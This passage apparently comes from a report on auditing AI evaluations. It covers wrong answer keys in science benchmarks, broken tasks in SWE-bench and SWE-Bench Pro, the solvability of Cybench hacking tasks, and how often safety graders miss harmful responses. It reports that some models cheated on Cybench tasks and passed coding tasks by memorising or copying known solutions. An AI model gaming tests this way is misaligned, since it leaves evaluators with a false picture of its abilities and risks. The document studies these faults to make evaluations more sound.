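Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 questions that the experts wanted to revise or remove, 16 from the least-solved group and five from the other. If faulty questions were equally common in both groups, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 times. The experts often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. Most of these questions need rewriting rather than a new answer key.

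The four hard questions that survived review show that a question can be hard without being faulty, as most of the never-passed tasks in Terminal-Bench 3 were. The experts saw only 40 of the 380 questions, so the other 340 may also contain faults, including wrong answer keys on questions of medium difficulty.

### How selecting hard questions selects wrong keys

When developers keep only the questions that current models fail, they collect questions with wrong answer keys, just as they collect unsolvable tasks. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect using ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could tell which original labels were wrong.

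Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Guo then selected the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and among these the share of wrong labels was 61%. The relationship between the two figures is

θ = πc / f,

where θ is the share of wrong labels after selection, π is the share before it, *f* is the proportion of all images that remain, and *c* is the proportion of wrongly labelled images that remain. Here π is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and θ is 61%, so *c* must be about 21%. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images remained. Stricter selection made the problem worse: each time the number of remaining images halved, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

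Careful construction can avoid this. ImageNet-A was also built from images that a model had misclassified, but Guo found wrong labels on only about 10% of them, no more than in ImageNet itself. This may be because its developers had people pick out clear pictures of a single object from the images the model got wrong.

Applying these results to biology questions is an inference, since Guo studied images and his companion paper on text benchmarks is still in preparation. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over, but the formula still applies. Under it, the share of wrong keys rises as long as models fail wrongly keyed questions more often than sound ones.

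Guo's images suggest another way to check questions that every model fails. For 71% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. Recording each answer only as right or wrong loses this information. An evaluator who keeps the answers can look for questions where several strong models give the same answer, but that answer isn't in the key. Such agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models can share a misconception, but it gives an expert a specific alternative to check.

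### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from more than a hundred subjects. It isn't a test of dangerous knowledge, and its rules exclude content related to weapons of mass destruction. It matters here because its developers selected questions that models failed, and several groups later checked the biology and chemistry answers.

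Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tried their questions on several leading models before submitting them. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to narrow them down. A question with a wrong answer key would pass the first stage almost automatically, so the reviewers had to catch it. They did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

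In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published research conflicted with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public benchmark.

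Much of the gap comes from how each side counted. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question's author reply to objections. When they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, their rate rose from 18% to 25%, very close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. The two sides also looked at slightly different sets of questions and measured different things. A key that conflicts with a published paper isn't always wrong, and experts can agree on a key that the literature contradicts.

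Phan and colleagues argue reasonably against relying on a single reviewer. In several disputes, one reviewer found a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which an outsider can't look up. Such a key may well be right, but an evaluator who can't confirm it has little reason to treat a model's different answer as a sign of ignorance. For a rule-out evaluation, the 25% figure is the more cautious one to plan with because it counts the questions that a qualified person disputes, whether or not the question's author successfully defends the answer.

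In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution. Several AI models then attempted each question up to eight times, and the team compared the models' answers with the key. Internal experts made the final decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them. The team put questions that nobody could settle into a separate group.

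| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The share of original answers that were wrong may be lower than 73%, because some revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound. In biology and medicine, however, 97.2% of the answer faults that the team classified were incorrect answers rather than vague, incomplete or badly formatted ones.

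The revisions raised models' accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14.4% to 52.5% on those questions. The faulty questions had therefore hidden much of what the models could do.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The team used models' answers as evidence in its review, so scores could also have risen because reviewers favoured answers that the models agreed on. The researchers also work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, although competing models gained by similar amounts. An audit would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had no model in the comparison and could not see the models' answers.

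A confident answer that contradicts the key is also worth checking, because the key may be wrong. Phan and colleagues had found that models were often highly confident in answers marked wrong, and took this as a sign that the models were making things up. But after Zhai and colleagues corrected the benchmark, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions, so part of its apparent overconfidence came from the benchmark. Unlike a correlation, this signal is still available when every model fails.

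### Tests of biological risk

The error rates above come from general science benchmarks. To assess biological risk, developers use tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories; LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills; and WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions stand in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The rate of wrong keys in each test depends on how its questions were written and selected, so the 18% or 29% from Humanity's Last Exam can't be used as an estimate for these tests.

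*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) examines how reliably one inexpensive commercial model answers questions from WMDP and LAB-Bench. Although the paper audits the model, its results also offer some indirect evidence about the answer keys. The model agreed with the key on 85.2% of WMDP's biology questions. The share of wrong keys therefore can't be much above 15%, unless the model matched many of them by luck or shares the key's mistakes, for example because it saw the published answers in training. On LAB-Bench's questions about scientific papers, the model agreed with the key only 40.2% of the time, which could mean that the model is weak, the questions are faulty, or both.

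The researchers also put the answer options in four different orders. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 37.4% of its cybersecurity questions. When they repeated each question four times unchanged, those figures were only 2.4% and 9.2%, so most of the inconsistency came from the order of the options. A single wrong answer may therefore reflect that order rather than a faulty key or missing knowledge. Before sending a never-solved multiple-choice question to an expert, an evaluator can quickly rule out this explanation by rerunning the question with the options in other orders.

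## Checking that agent tasks can be solved and are scored fairly

An agent task has more parts that can break than a written question does. The agent works on a computer with files, accounts, software and network connections, and a scoring program then inspects the result. If any of these parts is faulty, an agent that has the ability being tested can fail and get the same score as an agent that lacks it.

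### Four checks on a task

Suppose an agent's task is to restore a website from last night's backup. The scorer then loads the home page and compares it with a stored copy. Four checks would each find a different fault in this task.

The easiest check is to run a reference solution, one known to be correct, in the exact environment the agent will use, with the agent's account and tools. A script that works on the task author's computer may fail on the test machine if, for example, the agent's account doesn't have permission to open a backup drive. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) verified a valid solution for every security task before they tested any model. Inspect Evals' ready-to-run version of the hacking benchmark *Cybench* includes solution variants that evaluators can run to confirm that the challenges are solvable.

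A person who has seen neither the reference solution nor the scorer should try the task from the prompt alone, to find gaps in the instructions. If the drive holds two backups from last night and the prompt doesn't say which to use, that person will soon run into the problem. The reference solution can't reveal such gaps, because its author already knew what the scorer checks for.

The evaluator should also submit correct solutions that differ from the reference. Another restoring tool might print today's date at the foot of the page, and a scorer that compares pages character by character would reject the result. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of setting up and repairing the systems that software runs on, includes a second solution for each task and holds it to the same standard as the first. Its records show that the second solution passed its checks for 132 of the 136 tasks. The paper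 also cautions that a single run doesn't establish that the grading is stable. If a correct solution passes only nine times in ten, an able agent will fail one attempt in ten despite solving the task, so evaluators should run each solution several times.

The remaining check compares the agent's permissions, network access and time limits with what the task requires. If restoring the site takes twelve minutes and the system stops every command after ten, no agent can finish. Running the reference solution will reveal a limit that tight. But the reference solution may pass under a slightly looser limit that is still too short for an agent, which has to explore the system before it knows what to do.

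Limits on spending have a similar effect. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on Cybench and counted any run that exceeded its budget as a failure. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of the challenges with up to $2.10 per attempt, but only 76.1% with solutions costing $0.80 or less. An attacker who can spend more than the evaluator would get the higher figure.

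Evaluators must repeat these checks whenever they move a task to another system. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that teams build their test environments in different ways, which makes results hard to reproduce and verify. Small faults can also remain in published code for some time. In May 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* fixed an error in the limits on how many turns an agent could take in each challenge.

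### How OpenAI repaired SWE-bench

The history of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, shows that careful repair can fix many of a benchmark's flaws and still miss many others. Each task gives an agent the code of a real open-source project and a user's report of a problem. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix may fail them even if it is equally good.

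OpenAI had a safety reason to check the tasks in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. In its Preparedness Framework at the time, the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the Medium risk level for model autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some tasks were hard or impossible to solve, so the benchmark systematically underestimated this ability. In one task, a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, an agent had to make the program issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion that the agent couldn't see.

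OpenAI, working with the benchmark's creators, recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that at least one of them rated 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

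This rule also discards sound tasks, as OpenAI acknowledged. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently objected to 10% of the sound tasks, together they would remove 27% of them. This loss is acceptable if plenty of tasks remain, but it becomes a problem if reviewers object more often to difficult tasks, because the benchmark then loses the items that matter most to a rule-out argument.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But the new set was also easier. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the tasks in the new set.

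To separate the two effects, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose within these difficulty bands, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just difficult ones. If the new set had only contained more easy tasks, scores within each band would have stayed the same, as they roughly did on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose makers had selected easier tasks. The evidence is clearest for the two easiest bands, which have the most tasks, and weaker for the hard tasks that a safety evaluator would care about most.

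A rough calculation shows that some of the discarded tasks could be solved. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that were kept, which made up 31.7% of the total, so they account for about 10.5 percentage points of its original 16% score. The other 5.5 points must have come from discarded tasks, which means it solved about 8% of them.

### What the repair missed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

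They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details of the developers' solution that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other flaws.

One task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. Another task came from a code change that had fixed three problems. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three. The reference solution passes both tasks, so running it would not have exposed either fault. Submitting a second solution would have caught the first, and asking a person to work from the description alone would probably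 have caught both.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, all of which a strong model often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported this figure as a share of the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, since some of the other 362 tasks may also have faults.

All of these tasks had passed review by three developers in 2024. The later reviewers had an advantage because they could focus on tasks that o3 repeatedly failed. In 2024 the best agents failed most tasks, so a failure was little reason to suspect a flaw in the task. A benchmark can therefore need a new audit as models improve, even if nobody has changed it.

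OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's published release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to avoid the faults of earlier benchmarks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers built each environment by hand, and experts rewrote the task descriptions and added a list of requirements so that agents would know what they had to do to pass the tests. People also checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

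A day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from the AI model Claude. The most common problem it found was that the tests checked too little. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. The audit also found a task whose tests came from a version of the code that still contained a bug, so an agent that followed the requirements would fail. A reader who had audited the whole set replied that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, but gave few details of the method.

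In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from gaps that a competent developer could fill by following the project's conventions. A researcher read their findings and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

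In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Their judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, though the engineers more often found several faults in one task. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken overall and withdrew its recommendation.

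Two of the four kinds of fault in this audit, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, were also the main categories in the 2024 and February 2026 reviews. Those reviews had no separate categories for tests that check too little or for misleading prompts. The three reviews also examined different selections of tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| | SWE-bench (August 2024) | SWE-bench Verified (February 2026) | SWE-Bench Pro (July 2026) |
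|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks that people reviewed** | 1,699 chosen at random | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that a filter had flagged |
| **Reviewers per task** | 3 | At least 6 | 5 |
| **Share of reviewed tasks found faulty** | 68.3% | 59.4% | 87.1% (249 tasks) |
| **Share of the whole benchmark** | About 68.3% | At least 16.4% | At least 34.1%, if the engineers are right |

The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so nobody in this audit checked the 445 tasks the filter cleared. If 10% of those were also broken, the total would rise from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. If engineers had reviewed a random sample of 60 cleared tasks and found no faults, OpenAI could have said with about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the cleared tasks, or roughly 22, were broken.

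### How models pass broken tasks

If 249 of the 731 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than 65.9%. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks and failed 144, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that engineers called broken. The agents counted only 200 broken tasks, and the model must have passed at least 56 of those.

Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks that are easier to pass because their tests check too little. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, which describes a study by METR, reports the same fault in SWE-bench Verified. Four developers who maintain projects in the benchmark said they would reject about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests, in some cases because the code didn't fix the problem. But reviewers' standards also vary, since these developers approved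 only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had already adopted.

Lenient tests can't explain all the passes on SWE-Bench Pro. Engineers named them as the main fault in about 69 tasks, which leaves 180 with a different main fault. Since the model failed only 144 tasks in total, it must have passed at least 36 of these 180.

A model can pass a task with an overly strict test if it happens to make the same choices as the original developer. It may guess an unstated requirement from the rest of the code, or ignore a misleading instruction. It may also already know the answer. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis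 had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Strict tests can lower a model's score and lenient ones can raise it, so a safety evaluator needs to know which tasks have which fault, not just how many are broken. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings with SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish labels for individual tasks after either of the 2026 audits. Other developers who had used SWE-Bench Pro to judge their own models could learn that about 30% of its tasks were broken, but not which failures to discount.

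### Unsolved and unsolvable hacking tasks

Most hacking benchmarks use "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text (the flag) on a practice system. The scorer only has to compare the agent's answer with the flag, so every route earns the same credit. Overly strict tests like those found in SWE-bench are therefore less of a concern, and faults in the environment matter more.

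NYU CTF Bench is a set of 200 such challenges. *CyberEvolver* (2026) excluded eight of them, following a cleaning procedure from *Cyber-Zero* (2025), because the researchers could not start them reliably on their system. An evaluator who kept them would probably have recorded eight failures for every model, however capable.

Published scores on Cybench don't always cover the same tasks. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) describes 40 tasks from four competitions. The version maintained by Inspect Evals has 39, because the maintainers removed one in March 2026 over a concern about its software licence, not its solvability. Other researchers use smaller selections, so readers should check that two scores cover the same tasks before comparing them.

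At least one human team solved each of the original challenges in competition, the fastest in 2 minutes and the slowest in almost 25 hours. The original challenges were therefore solvable, but a copy on another system may still have a fault.

Results from strong models help show whether tasks can be solved. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on each of the 39 tasks, and it succeeded in 94.1% of runs. If three tasks had been impossible, it could have scored no more than 92.3%, so at most two are impossible. Even two is doubtful, because all seven failures were runs in which the model refused to continue.

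*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) shows why it would be misleading to treat unsolved tasks as unsolvable. The researchers ran several scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks, and 16 of the tasks remained unsolved. GPT-5.5 failed every run on at most two tasks, so it must have solved at least 14 of these 16 at least once. Deleting all 16 as broken would have removed the hardest tasks in the set.

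A pass shows that a task has a working solution only if the model didn't cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that, with its baseline prompt, every pass on five of 23 Cybench tasks came from cheating. Evaluators should therefore read the record of a run before they use it as proof that a task can be solved.

They should do the same with failures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% in the study by Kassianik and colleagues, far below the older GPT-5.5. It refused in 106 of its 117 runs and solved the challenge in all 11 others. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused in all 117 runs, which the researchers attribute to the model's safeguards. A table that listed these scores without the refusal counts would make two of the newest models look like the least capable.

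### Whether the agent reached the tested skill

Even on a sound task, an agent may fail before it reaches the part the evaluator wanted to test. Suppose a memory test hides a door code in a letter, and the agent has to use the code at the end of a long errand. An agent that never finds the letter will fail at the door, but that failure doesn't measure its memory. Shao and colleagues use "exposure" to mean the point at which an agent can first use the tested skill, and they recommend reporting how many runs reach it.

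They built a security task along these lines. The agent had to find a piece of information on a practice network, complete between 2 and 20 other steps, and then use the information to get the final result. Checkpoints recorded its progress and counted only if the record of the run contained evidence for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in five of 15. Flash found the information in only six runs and succeeded in five of those. Nine of its ten failures therefore came before it needed to remember and reuse the information, although its overall score made it look poor at that skill.

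Success after exposure could mislead if only the agent's best runs get that far. The researchers therefore tested what had held Flash back. In many failed runs, it seemed to have tried the wrong type of connection, so they ran each of 92 versions of the task under three conditions: with a short hint about which type of connection each service used, with an uninformative message of the same length, and with no message.

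Across 87 complete pairs of runs, Flash found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% of runs with the uninformative message. In 32 pairs, only one of the two runs found it, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. If the hint had made no difference, an imbalance this large would arise by chance about three times in a million. Of the 88 runs in which Flash received the hint and found the information, 86 succeeded. Runs that needed the hint to reach the tested skill therefore usually succeeded at it.

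The missing five pairs show why evaluators should record technical failures separately. An error in the researchers' own software stopped seven of the 276 runs, five of them with the uninformative message. If the team had counted those five as model failures, the success rate at finding the information would have fallen from 65.5% to 62.0%, and the hint would have seemed more helpful than it was.

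An early failure to find the information is a real limitation if the threat is an agent that attacks a network with no human help. It is less reassuring if the threat is a person using the agent as an assistant, because that person might supply the same hint. The hint raised Flash's final success rate from 64.4% to 94.3%, so the lower figure would understate what the person and the agent could do together.

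Cybench divides its tasks into subtasks, so evaluators can see how far an agent got. But partial progress alone doesn't show whether the agent reached the step that requires the tested skill, so an evaluator still has to decide in advance which step that is.

The explanation for one model's failures may not apply to the next. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect, and finding the information no longer reliably led to success. More of the newer model's failures came later in the task, so an evaluator who assumed that it, too, was failing at the search stage would have discounted failures that were evidence about the tested skill.

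## Checking the graders and prompts in tests of refusal and behaviour

A test of whether a model withholds harmful help, or acts harmfully when it has the chance, seldom has one fixed correct answer. In a hacking challenge, a program can compare the agent's answer with a hidden flag, but here a grader has to judge each response. Every harmful response that the grader marks as harmless makes the model look safer than it is.

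### How graders label a response

The simplest grader is a keyword rule, which searches the response for phrases like "I can't help with that" and counts any match as a refusal. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed, and the model says it can't help with a break-in but then explains which tool opens that kind of padlock. The rule would count this response as a refusal. A rule that searches for dangerous words instead will miss a harmful answer that uses different words or another language.

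A language model used as a grader can judge what comes after an opening apology. Evaluators usually give it a rubric, a written list of what counts as harmful. If the rubric describes one way of doing something dangerous, the grader may give a low harm score to an answer that describes another way. The grader may also lack context. A reply that mentions a colleague's new job looks innocent unless the grader has been told that the job was a secret.

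Some graders count a response as harmful only if it meets several conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of leading models. Its grader uses the model GPT-5.4-mini to score how fully a response complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is, and how much of the harmful content listed in a rubric it contains. The response must reach the cut-off on all three scores to count as harmful. This keeps false alarms low, but the grader misses a harmful response if even one score is too low. If each check independently caught 90% of harmful responses, the grader would catch only 73%.

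Human experts can recognise a dangerous answer that the rubric doesn't cover, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. A generalist may mistake a dense technical answer for textbook background. A specialist may mark an answer as safe because everyone in the field knows it, even though the person asking doesn't.

### Comparing a grader with people

Evaluators estimate how often a grader misses harmful responses by having people label a sample of the responses it graded. The labellers should not see the grader's verdicts, which could sway them in doubtful cases. They also need written criteria and some practice. FAR.AI's five labellers began by labelling the same ten responses, then discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions.

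Two people should label part of the sample independently, because a grader can't be expected to agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. FAR.AI did this for 20% of its sample and measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The sample must contain enough harmful responses to estimate the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it catches. If a grader catches 18 of 20, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. A random sample may contain too few harmful responses. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, 600 random responses will include only about six.

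Evaluators can get more harmful cases by sampling extra responses that the grader flagged. They still need many responses that it cleared, because any harmful ones it missed will be among them. They also have to adjust the results for the uneven sampling.

Evaluators should break down results by subject area, because an overall average would hide differences between subjects. For example, a grader may easily recognise malicious code but lack the biology knowledge to recognise a dangerous protocol. Finally, people should recheck the responses on which the grader and the first labeller disagreed, because the labeller may have been wrong.

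### What FAR.AI's grader missed

FAR.AI's team labelled 600 responses and at first marked 260 as harmful. The grader had missed 74 of these and had flagged 10 others that the team considered harmless. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 disagreements without seeing the grader's verdict or the original label. They confirmed 58 of the 74 misses and reclassified the other 16 as harmless. They also decided that two of the 10 apparent false alarms were harmful.

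After these changes, the grader had missed 58 of 246 harmful responses, or 23.6% (95% interval 18.7% to 29.3%). It had wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless ones, or 2.3% (1.1% to 4.4%). Evaluators need both rates to correct a score for grader error. The share of harmful responses missed varied by subject.

| Subject area | Harmful responses | Missed | Share missed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 60 | 20 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) |
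| Explosives | 52 | 14 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) |
| Cyber | 44 | 5 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) |

The grader agreed with the final labels on 89% of responses but missed almost a quarter of the harmful ones. Agreement was high overall because most responses in the sample were harmless, and the grader was nearly always right about those.

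The grader's miss rate in biology could affect the leaderboard's verdicts. Timm and colleagues count a technique for getting past a model's safeguards as reliable in a subject area only if the grader records harmful answers to at least 75% of that area's requests. If the grader missed a third of the harmful answers to biology requests, a technique that worked every time would score about 67% and wouldn't count. In cybersecurity, the same technique would score about 89%. On Grok 4.5, the team found reliable techniques in each of the other four areas but none in biology. The grader recorded ten reliable biology techniques on the older Grok 4.3, so it can't miss a third of the harmful answers for every technique. Even so, finding none in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cybersecurity would be.

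Reviewing only the disagreements also favours the grader. Every label the reviewers changed had conflicted with the grader's verdict, so every change made the label match it. Nobody rechecked the other 516 responses, including 330 that both the grader and the first labeller had judged harmless. If 16 of those 330 were harmful, the grader's miss rate would be 28.2% instead of 23.6%.

Such shared errors are plausible because the labellers were experienced in attacking models but not subject specialists. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check, not whether it was correct. A labeller and an AI grader could both mistake a useful biology answer for general background. Mixing a random sample of the cases where labeller and grader agreed into the second review would help expose these errors, especially if specialists did the reviewing.

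The 23.6% figure also depends on how FAR.AI chose the sample, so evaluators can't apply it to a test with a different mix of flagged and cleared responses. Of the 600 responses, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the team picked roughly equal numbers of responses that the grader had flagged and cleared. People judged 97% of the flagged responses and 28% of the cleared ones to be harmful. If the grader flagged only 100 of 1,000 responses in a full test and the same percentages applied, 97 flagged responses and about 250 cleared ones would be harmful, and the grader would have missed 72% of the harmful responses. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model with few flagged responses is likely to refuse more clearly.

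The other 200 responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely gave harmful answers. The first labellers marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as harmful, but the grader had flagged none of them. The reviewers reclassified all five as harmless, so neither model had a confirmed harmful response. The grader's sensitivity on these two models is therefore unknown.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge the high miss rate but argue that it doesn't affect comparisons between models. The data support this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, whose miss rates were 24.7% and 23.0%. The data can't support it for the models that looked safest, because a grader's miss rate can only be measured when a model gives harmful responses.

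### Label defects across many benchmarks

People can label a few hundred responses, but a cheap second grader can cover whole benchmarks and flag labels to check. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that answers set questions with probabilities instead of text. The study used 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including deception, giving in to harmful requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most of the responses came from small open models, and the labels came from each benchmark's own scoring method. The researchers then examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the label.

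They found problems with the labels in eight benchmarks. In four, the scoring rule or AI judge was defective. Two of these test sycophancy, one tests whether a model obeys instructions planted in the material it reads, and one, AbstentionBench, tests whether a model declines questions it can't answer. The other four come from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games about ethical choices. Their labels depend on notes about the consequences of each choice. Jev did not see these notes, so its disagreement with the labels doesn't show that they are wrong.

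Only 11 of the 44 benchmarks had validated labels, meaning that the labels followed directly from known answers or that someone had measured how well the scoring agreed with human judgments. Another 25 had no such validation, including three of the four benchmarks on harmful requests and all four on deception. Their labels may still be right, but readers have no measured error rate for them.

Tests of Jev also show how much a grader can depend on context. The researchers ran Jev on PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model reveals private information, with and without the list of secrets. Jev scored a randomly chosen leak higher than a randomly chosen harmless response 79% of the time without the list and 95% of the time with it. A monitor watching real conversations wouldn't have such a list, but the designers of a test do and can give it to the grader.

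Using a second grader like this costs little. One pass over 19 benchmarks that normally rely on AI judges cost $0.30, about one sixty-third of what the judges would cost at list price. On responses to the StrongREJECT benchmark of forbidden requests, Jev agreed with human labels almost as well as the benchmark's own scorer (a kappa of 0.809 versus 0.811). But comparing two graders has the same weakness as FAR.AI's second review, because it won't reveal a harmful response that both clear.

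### Correct labels that measure the wrong thing

Even when every label is correct, a model may be able to predict the labels without recognising any danger. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined six benchmarks that test whether a model recognises an unsafe situation from a picture and a request. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains. The question is harmless if the picture was taken from above a rail yard, but not if the user is standing on the track.

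In the chat part of MSSBench, one of the six benchmarks, the unsafe pictures tend to be larger. A rule that classifies a picture as unsafe whenever its longest side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the labels right. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. A model that had learned this pattern would appear to recognise danger when it was only responding to image size.

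There is little sign that the leading models did this. The researchers built a corrected set of 88 picture pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on it, and two other commercial models, Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored almost the same as on the original set.

In another benchmark, HoliSafe, the wording of the request largely reveals whether a case is unsafe. Models could distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones about as well without the picture. Their scores may still show that they recognise dangerous requests, but are weak evidence that they understand what the picture shows. Evaluators can check for this problem by rerunning the test without the pictures and seeing whether the score falls.

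The train example also shows that a model can label a picture correctly and still give an unsafe answer. The small model LFM2.5-VL-3B correctly classified the picture taken on the track as unsafe, but when asked the user's question with no mention of safety, it gave an explanation of shutter speeds that didn't mention the track. A test that scored only the classification would pass this model, even though its user would get no warning.

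### Grader errors that made a model look less safe

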